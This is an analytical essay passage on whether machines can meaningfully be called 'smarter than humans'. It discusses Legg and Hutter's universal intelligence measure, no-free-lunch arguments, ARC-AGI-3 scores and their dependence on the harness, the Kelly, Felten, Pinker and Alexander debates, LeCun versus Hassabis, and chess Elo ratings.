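There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is the best one. Intelligence tests already reward its use. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

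### A ranking worked out by hand

A simplified example has only three environments. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left button, the second for alternating between two buttons, and the third for winning at chess. One agent is a simple learner that knows nothing about chess. The other is a chess program that acts at random outside chess. The environments' complexities are invented and far too small, to keep the arithmetic easy.

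| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325. The chess program scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 1/64 = 0.203, so the learner is more intelligent by this measure. With equal weights, the chess program would have scored higher, averaging a reward of 0.67 against the learner's 0.57. Legg and Hutter reason similarly about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It would do extremely well in one fairly complex environment but badly in a huge number of simpler ones, so it would score below a basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

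### What the formula achieves

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, except for agents that try to do badly. The table-keeping program does better, and a version that remembers its last two steps does better still, because it can learn to alternate. An agent that also plans two steps ahead will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing, to get the larger reward for sliding down, while a short-sighted agent mostly rests at the bottom for a small reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

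The formula defines "smarter than humans" exactly, as having a higher Υ than any human. IQ cannot define it, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Humans also have no special place on the Υ scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. A 2011 experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small environments with random structure, provides a little evidence for this. Legg and Veness (2011) report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the people did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm from the 1980s. They suspect that the patterns in such environments suit algorithms better than people, and they consider the test quite different from Legg and Hutter's measure.

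The scale also has a maximum, because no agent can score above AIXI and AIXI scores less than 1. This matters for Chalmers's argument because a machine that starts at 0.5 could improve by 10 per cent only seven times before the next improvement took it past 1. Proportionate growth therefore can't continue for long on this scale, even if each machine is better than the last.

### The reference machine

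The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so complexity is relative to a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter admitted that such a change could still alter the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

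Changing the program lengths by a few bits can reverse the ranking in the three-environment example. Suppose a different reference machine has a built-in instruction for chess, so that chess takes 1 bit while the button games take 3 and 4 bits. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/8 and 1/16 for the button games. The learner now scores 0.16 and the chess program 0.59, although neither agent has changed.

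Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is restricted. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe the bias can be. In one of their examples, an agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. They chose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, so every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending entirely on its first move. If AIXI's first move leads to hell, the supposedly perfect agent scores below 0.001. They also proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing at all, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent,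 is "entirely subjective".

One objection is that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. But they point out that nobody has managed to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one by looking at how easily the machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring short translation programs doesn't help either, because someone has to choose the machine for which the translations must be short.

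Legg and Veness tested how much this matters in practice. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that six agents collected. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random choice at the bottom to an approximation of AIXI at the top. Small changes to the reference machine made no real difference. With fewer turns, the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. These results are reassuring about ordinary agents on one plain machine, but Legg and Veness describe them as only one data point.

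A ranking could avoid the problem if one agent dominated the other, since the dominant agent would score higher on every reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens across all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, there is an environment that rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Legg and Hutter had described a similar case. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No", but anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round gets shot. An observant player has learned by then to say "Yes" and dies, while one who hasn't spotted the pattern may survive. Even a very intelligent agent will do worse than a foolish one in some environment, so ranking them requires a judgement about which environments count most.

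### Uncomputable scores and unlimited computing

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though no finite set of checks can confirm that a sequence qualifies. Legg and Veness built an approximate test of intelligence by discarding any program that ran for too long. The definition can therefore make "smarter than humans" meaningful even if it doesn't provide a way to settle every close case.

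The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses, much as Chalmers's measure leaves out speed. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that needs a century per move scores the same as one that makes identical moves instantly. An impossibly large table of precomputed answers would score as well as an elegant program. Kurzweil, by contrast, defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter answer that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as important but separate from intelligence. Their score does reward learning from few observations, since an agent that needs many will usually miss rewards while it learns.

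### The no-free-lunch argument

Another objection is that no agent can be generally better than another. It relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees the weather on two days and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day records. The rule "same as yesterday" is right for four of them, and so is the rule "opposite of yesterday". If all eight records are equally likely, no rule can do better than a coin toss. More generally, all learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. If each case has ten possible answers, every algorithm gets an average of 90 per cent of unseen cases wrong.

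Some critics, including the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds, conclude that universal intelligence is impossible, because any success on one set of problems would have to be offset by failure on others. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. They knew of no similar result for their own formula in 2007, though Hibbard later proved one for a version restricted to finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory.

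Giving every possible problem equal weight is a strange assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under this assumption, a sky that had been blue for a thousand years would still be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that the great majority of possible problems are close to random noise, so equal weighting gives noise almost all the weight. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when every problem in a set is equally likely, a no-free-lunch result holds exactly when the set includes every reshuffling of each problem. If a week with five dry days followed by two wet ones is possible, every other order of those seven days must be just as likely. Real weather does not meet this condition, because wet and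 dry days come in spells.

The objection also leads to an implausible conclusion, since with equal weights a person would be no better at prediction than a mouse or a coin. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly says that the theorems would make general intelligence futile, contrary to experience.

Wolpert had a good answer to part of this. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), he accepted that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but argued that their actual distribution could just as well favour one algorithm as another. Anyone who claims that one algorithm has an advantage therefore has to justify a particular distribution. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz replied that weighting all problems equally is itself a strong bias, since it amounts to certainty that the world is irregular and that nobody can learn from experience.

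Schurz's reply is persuasive, but it doesn't show which distribution is right, which is partly an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems, are well suited to that structure. If so, the theorem doesn't prevent machines from surpassing people at those problems.

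A looser version of the objection appeals to trade-offs. No animal is the fittest in every habitat, so perhaps no mind can be the best at every task. Even if this is true, a trade-off becomes unavoidable only once a system reaches the limit of what is possible. People are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and there is no evidence that people have reached that limit.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

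In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 attempts and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A chess program whose programmers supplied all its skill would get little credit for playing well, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula would give it full credit in the chess environment.

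Chollet's ideas led to the ARC-AGI series of tests, which began in 2019. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the first two versions tested reasoning on static puzzles, while the third also requires exploration, planning and memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need.

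The format of ARC-AGI-3 is close to Legg and Hutter's, with an agent learning about an unknown environment by acting in it, but the choice of environments is very different. The games rely only on basic knowledge that people share, and the designers tested them on people to set the difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore built around human abilities, although its games avoid language and specialist knowledge.

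People can solve every environment in the test. The best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026. Its successors did far better, but their scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information the model keeps between moves.

| Date in 2026 | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model tested | Official test | about 0.5% |
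| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference between the last two rows. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the better result cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness.

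Other systems show the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 per cent officially. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, but its claim is consistent with the other results.

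### What counts as the agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, these scores belong to different agents. They define an agent by how it acts on the complete history of its interaction with the environment, so a model that loses most of its earlier reasoning is a different agent from the same model with its reasoning intact. The question "Is Astra smarter than a person at these games?" is therefore incomplete without a specified harness.

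One reasonable argument for the adapter is that people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the adapter uses features specific to one company's models, whereas the Standard harness is provider-neutral, as Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. This makes the Standard harness better for comparing companies' models. TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

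ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This shows that it was more efficient than a typical tester at learning games designed to be easy for people. Even the 99.9 per cent doesn't establish that Astra is superhuman at the games, because a superhuman player has to beat the best human. The result also leaves out computing cost, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, because the efficiency score counts actions, not dollars.

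The choice of environments can matter as much as the harness. In Insa-Cabrera's random environments, a simple algorithm from the 1980s scored about as well as people in 2011. Fifteen years later, far more capable systems scored below 1 per cent on games that people could solve. These results don't conflict, because the two tests reward different abilities. They also don't establish the writer Kevin Kelly's stronger claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, since each comparison is clear once the tasks and the set-up are fixed. Combining many benchmarks into one index, as Epoch AI does, reduces the dependence on any single test.

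The best official score rose from about 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent in roughly six months, a large improvement even without the adapter. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published when it launched the model. It is much less certain whether Astra had overtaken people. On the Standard harness it was still well short of solving every game, but with the adapter it solved almost all of them in fewer moves than most of the testers.

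## Kelly's objection that "smarter than humans" has no meaning

Legg and Hutter's formula can rank any two agents because it fixes in advance how much each environment counts. Kevin Kelly rejects the whole idea of ranking minds. In April 2017 Kelly published an essay in the online magazine Backchannel, which is also on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, for roughly these reasons:

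1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and a mind can have more or less of each.
2. Every mind specialises. It is strong in some kinds of thinking and weak in others, because no design can be the best at everything.
3. So there is no ladder of minds, with animals on the lower rungs, people above them and machines on their way past.
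4. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

Kelly's evidence for step 1 comes mostly from animals. He doubts that anyone could rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures of animal thinking but no overall one. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Machines are just as uneven. A calculator is exceptionally good at sums, and a search engine stores billions of web pages. He expects future machines to think in ways that no animal does, much as aeroplanes fly with propellers and fixed wings, and he would call them "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

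For step 2, Kelly relies on an engineering maxim, illustrated by the Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably but none very well. He thinks a mind that did everything would have the same defect. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do. He predicts the same for thinking: "no one entity will do all we do better".

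That prediction is hard to square with step 4, because it can be true or false only if beating people at everything they do is a meaningful idea. Kelly's list of minds that could be superior to ours in some way also includes one like a human mind that answers faster. It would do at least as well as its human counterpart at every task and better at any task with a deadline, so it would dominate that person. His remark that AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten, also presupposes a scale on which "twice as smart" means something.

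### Felten's centre fielder

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied the same year on the CITP Blog, in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. He noted that all of Kelly's objections could be true and machines could still surpass people, because a superior machine doesn't have to think like a human or improve without limit. He had no firm view on whether human intelligence has many dimensions, and he thought the question was open for machines. AI researchers had mostly built a separate solution for each problem, but someone might later find a single method that beats people at nearly everything.

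Felten was firm that "smarter" can have a meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions, and he used baseball as an example. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge which pitches to swing at, hit accurately and hit hard. These are different skills, but every major league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. They are therefore better centre fielders than he is, regardless of how much throwing matters compared with running. In the same way, one mind can be smarter than another by being better in every dimension.

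This is enough to show that "no meaning" doesn't follow from "many dimensions". One of Felten's readers replied that people know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them, but may not understand the components of intelligence as well. The reader also suspected that if machines work differently from brains, "intelligence" means two different things. The second worry doesn't affect comparisons of performance, since a crane can lift more than a weightlifter without having muscles. The first is more serious, because a machine that is better than people at every skill on a list may still be worse at a skill that nobody thought to include.

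### Three systems and four tasks

The scores below are for an imaginary person and two imaginary machines, with each task marked out of 100.

| System | Arithmetic | Translation | Planning a trip | Writing jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| Machine A | 95 | 75 | 65 | 80 |
| Machine B | 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 |

Machine A matches the person at jokes and does better at everything else, so it dominates. Its weighted average is higher under any choice of weights, except that the two tie if jokes get all the weight.

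Machine B scores higher than the person at arithmetic and translation but lower at planning and jokes. With equal weights, B averages 65 and the person 62.5. If jokes count twice as much as each of the other tasks, B drops to 58 and the person rises to 66. The two tie when jokes count 1.2 times as much, so B leads at a weight of 1.1 and the person at 1.3, and nothing in the scores favors one weight over the other.

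The marking scheme can also reverse the result. Suppose a different judge gives 100 to the person's jokes and machine A's jokes, and 10 to machine B's. The jokes are still ranked in the same order, but with equal weights the person now averages 67.5 and B averages 60. Machine A stays ahead of the person because dominance depends only on the order within each task.

Ranking the two machines against each other also requires weights, since B is better than A at arithmetic and translation. Counting the tasks each system wins is not a reliable substitute for weights, because it can produce a circular ranking. If three systems score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three tasks, the first beats the second on two tasks, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

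Dominance has its own weakness, since each added task is another on which the machine might fall short. If a machine has a 99 per cent chance of at least matching the best human at each of 100 independent tasks, its chance of doing so at all of them is only 37 per cent. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, so the chance there is zero.

Felten concluded that if machine intelligence remains a bundle of separate abilities, machines will surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, and there may be a long period in which machines are better at some things and people at others. In 2017, he thought this period had already lasted for years.

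### Whether trade-offs protect people

Kelly could give up the claim about meaning and still predict that no single machine will ever be in machine A's position. His reason for the prediction is that a general-purpose device can't outperform specialised ones. That may well be true, but a machine doesn't have to outperform specialised machines to outperform people. A single computer could lose to a dedicated chess program and translate worse than a dedicated translation program, yet still do both better than any human.

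The comparison with industrial machinery is also weaker for software. A crane bolted to a racing car makes a bad crane and a bad car, but a chess program and a translation program can share a computer without either getting worse. The combined system needs more memory and a way to choose the right program for each job, and it might choose badly, but this trade-off is much milder than the one between lifting and racing.

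### Whether there is one thing to improve

Robin Hanson, the economist who accepted Chalmers's premises, had raised a related objection in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He considered a general theory of intelligence to be much the same as a general theory of "betterness". A reader illustrated the comparison in the comments with someone who supposes that a single mechanism makes tea, cars and planets better, so that turning up one knob would improve them all. Hanson wrote that such general theories "can exist, but are unlikely to add great power".

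This is a good reason to doubt that one insight will make a machine better at everything, but it doesn't show that "smarter" is meaningless, because "better" isn't. A car that is faster, safer, cheaper and more comfortable than another is a better car, and buyers can see this without a theory of betterness. The reader who explained the comparison also thought it was ridiculous, since it is easier to imagine a mechanism behind many kinds of intelligent behaviour than one behind both tea and planets. But imagining a mechanism doesn't show that it exists, and Hanson's doubt was about how much such a theory would achieve.

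Another commenter argued that a machine could never safely improve itself, because it can only recognise intelligence up to its own level and couldn't tell a smarter successor from an insane one. This is too strong, since a weak chess player who can't judge a grandmaster's moves can still see who wins, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The problem is more serious for tasks such as political advice, where a bad answer may look good for years.

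The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to "superintelligence" in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker defends IQ tests and *g*, the general factor that psychologists derive from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The writer Sarah Constantin had asked whether *g* might still make sense well beyond the human maximum, and Pinker thought it would not. He compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine often has better suspension and a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a supervehicle by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant sky-high scores on parts of an IQ test, it had existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall digits far better than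 any person.

He went on to compare superintelligence with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and would recognise Superman. But no single physiology produces all these abilities, and more steroids won't either. People have built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, using a different technology for each, and the word "superpower" didn't help them do it.

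Aaronson replied that a concept is coherent if people could recognise an example of it. By that standard, Pinker had already conceded that superintelligence is coherent, and the remaining question was whether anyone could build it. Pinker answered that by "incoherent" he meant that the word "superintelligence" corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world. Aaronson then imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the computer and asks why one device would let people talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, as if the same superpower enabled them all. This reasoning has the same form as Pinker's, and it would have been wrong.

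The computer is a strong counterexample to the form of the argument, but it doesn't show that intelligence will turn out the same way. Pinker also had practical doubts that don't depend on analogy. He argued that driving is a simple goal with few controls, yet years of heavy investment had not solved it, so "everything" would be vastly harder. He also saw little commercial reason to duplicate a whole human being, and mentioned the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. Aaronson regarded most of this as a disagreement about timescales. These doubts are about what people will build, so they make sense only if "better than humans at everything" already means something.

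### Alexander's bundles of correlations

Felten's reply covers machine A, but it doesn't cover comparisons where each side is better at something, and almost every real comparison is like that. A few toddlers could probably have picked up a new accent better than Einstein, but almost everyone would still call Einstein smarter than a toddler.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), explains such judgements by treating concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and many other things. People use one word for all of these because someone who is better at one is usually better at the others. But Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lift less weight,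 and then the question of who is stronger has no objective answer. Alexander says the same about whether Einstein or Beethoven was smarter.

Whether "intelligence" is a useful word in this sense depends on how closely mental abilities go together. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Alexander reports that among people who take the SAT, an American university entrance test, verbal and mathematical scores have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between grip strength in the dominant hand and in the other hand. So if it is reasonable to call a person "strong", it seems reasonable to call a person "intelligent" too.

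Even with those correlations, many pairs of people can't be ranked. If scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.72 means that in about three out of four random pairs, the same person has the higher score on both halves of the SAT. In the other pairs, each person is better at one half, so neither dominates, even with only two tests. Alexander mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks it is equally fair to be surprised that the best player in the world didn't score higher or that someone selected only for chess was in the top 1 per cent.

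Pinker credited AI's successes to ingenuity directed at particular problems. Alexander also argues that OpenAI succeeded by doing the opposite, training one very large network on a lot of data without designing in much knowledge of language. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT. Alexander expects a large enough network to become smarter than humans in many ways, though perhaps not in every way, since humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way.

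Alexander argues only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and he leaves open whether one will happen. He compares it to a "strength explosion", in which a box of steroids has a very tight lid and anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still. That story is coherent, but it gives no reason to expect that such a box exists.

### Correlations in people and in machines

Chalmers cautions that abilities which go together in people may not go together in machines. This is a problem for Alexander's reply, because his bundles depend on correlations between abilities, and the causes he lists for those correlations are mostly human ones, such as schooling, childhood nutrition, lead exposure and ageing. None of these applies to a pocket calculator, which handles digits flawlessly but has no vocabulary. This is not a problem for Felten's reply, because dominance doesn't depend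 on correlations.

Different abilities in machines can also have a common cause. A bigger network with more training data tends to improve at many tasks at once, which is how Alexander explains the GPT models' improvement. But three models from one company, built by broadly the same method, are weak evidence about machines in general.

Tight correlations among AI models' scores on different tasks, such as those behind a combined benchmark index, can justify ranking the models against one another, but better evidence about machines wouldn't show where people belong in that ranking. Suppose three people score 10, 20 and 30 at arithmetic and 60, 70 and 80 at jokes, while three machines score 90, 95 and 100 at arithmetic and 10, 20 and 30 at jokes, with each group listed in the same order both times. Within each group the ranking is the same on both tasks, so it is easy to say which person is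 smartest and which machine is smartest. But every machine beats every person at arithmetic and loses to every person at jokes, so the two rankings don't show which group is smarter.

Continued progress could still make the comparison clear. If each new machine gains 10 points at jokes and keeps its lead in arithmetic, the ninth scores 90 at jokes and dominates all three people. Alexander's clear cases also involve large leads. Einstein is so far ahead of a toddler at so many things that the exceptions hardly matter, and a machine would need a comparable lead over people for its exceptions to matter as little.

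### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, Kelly's claim that human minds are specialised became the subject of a public quarrel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic say they are pursuing. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, describes AGI as AI that is as smart as people at a wide range of tasks. He notes that definitions have been flexible and that the quest has helped companies win investment.

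Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying of humans at chess, "We suck." He said people lack the memory to search through many lines of play, and that their apparent generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but he claimed that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more striking that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science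 and the 747 than that people play chess badly.

LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, whatever they could do in theory. For example, a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs has to cover 1,024 combinations. There are 2^1024 such rules, a number with 309 digits, and no brain could learn more than a vanishing fraction of them.

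But a patient person could learn *any one* of them by memorising 1,024 answers. Hassabis's claim is about learning any given task, and the paper's strongest point is about learning all of them, so both can be right. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a position between the two. It concedes that people can't learn to do everything that is physically possible, but argues for human generality by pointing to the many problems people have solved that their ancestors, who built nothing more complicated than spears, never faced.

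None of this supports Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards because computers play far better. They are saying that machines are better than the best human at a task, which is a clear use of "superhuman". LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, yet a forum post called *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent".

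The paper rejects seven published definitions of AGI as inconsistent, infeasible or impossible to assess. One is Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which it rejects on the grounds that no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. This seems unfair, since their formula is a scale and a system can have a place on it without being near the top. In place of AGI, the paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks that they can't. It would measure this by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

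Measuring learning speed has advantages over listing finished skills, because no such list can be complete, but it still requires deciding how much weight to give each task. One system might learn chess in an hour and protein folding in a month, and another might do the reverse. The paper limits the comparison to tasks with "utility" but deliberately leaves that word undefined, so whoever defines it will also decide which of the two systems is more intelligent.

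Neither side had changed its position much by Google's 2026 developer conference, where Hassabis said humanity was standing in the foothills of the singularity. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* presents this alongside LeCun's view that current language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is what a system does when it doesn't already know the answer.

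### Which comparisons survive

Kelly's objection doesn't apply to comparisons on a single task under fixed conditions, and Kelly makes several of these himself. It also doesn't apply to the claim that a machine does at least as well as humans on every task in a stated list and better on at least one. Even if the machine does worse on some tasks, it can still be called better overall if it comes out ahead under every set of weights that anyone would seriously defend, since it then doesn't matter that no one set is uniquely correct.

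*Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) proposes comparing people and machines only on particular tasks and dropping general intelligence as too vague. It proves that no finite number of questions can establish what rule a hidden system is following, because another rule could give the same answers to all of them and a different answer to the next. The proof is correct, but it applies equally to surgeons, however many examinations they have passed. Hospitals still hire surgeons based on a good sample of their work, and a good sample of tasks can similarly support a conclusion about a machine.

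Whether a system like machine B is smarter than the person has no definite answer until someone chooses weights, though we can say exactly which weights favour the machine and which favour the person. Calling it "twice as smart" also requires a scale with meaningful ratios.

No one can therefore test the extrapolation argument's conclusion without a list of tasks, and the choice of list can change the predicted date by decades.

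## Chess, and how often technologies jump

The forecast has already come true for chess. The first two "chess-playing machines", from 1769 and 1868, were hoaxes with a human player hidden inside. Real machines entered the range of human ability in the 1950s, overtook the best player around the turn of the century and have kept improving since, so the whole transition is on record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that programmers put so much work into chess partly because some people had long regarded it as a sign of general intelligence.

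### The Elo rating

Chess players measure their strength with the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. Player A's expected score in a game against player B is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the players' ratings. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, so E is the average number of points per game that A should score over many games. If the players never draw, E is A's probability of winning.

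In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, 51 points above the highest human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2851. Rybka's expected score E is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−51/400)), or about 0.57. Without draws, Rybka should have won about 57 games out of 100 against Kasparov.

After a game, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, usually 10 for top players. If Kasparov had beaten Rybka, he would have scored 1 against an expected 0.43 and gained 5.7 points.

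Neither formula depends on how a player chooses moves. As Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) notes, the ratings come from game results, so a person who relies on experience and a program that searches millions of positions are rated in the same way. We can therefore say that one player is stronger without a theory of thinking, and because chess is a single task, we don't have to decide how much weight to give different tasks. Rating gaps also have a fixed meaning, unlike the gaps between most benchmark scores. A lead of 400 points always means an expected score ten times the opponent's. The zero point is arbitrary, though, so a player rated 2800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1400.

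Elo has weaknesses. A single rating for each player can't represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Ratings are also comparable only between players linked by games, either against each other or through a chain of opponents. Most of the computer record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Its ratings match human ratings only as well as games between people and programs have calibrated the two scales. Rybka's lead of 51 points is therefore weak evidence that it was better than Kasparov, though a lead of several hundred points would be hard to attribute to these weaknesses.

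### From beginner to champion

Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* rates a novice at 800, an intermediate player at 1700, an expert at 2300 and the highest-rated human ever at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The best machines' ratings are as follows.

| Year | Program | Rating | Where the rating comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | A diagram without a source |
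| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | Swedish list |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish list |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | just under 3500 | Its developers |
| July 2020 | Best program listed | 3558 | Swedish list |

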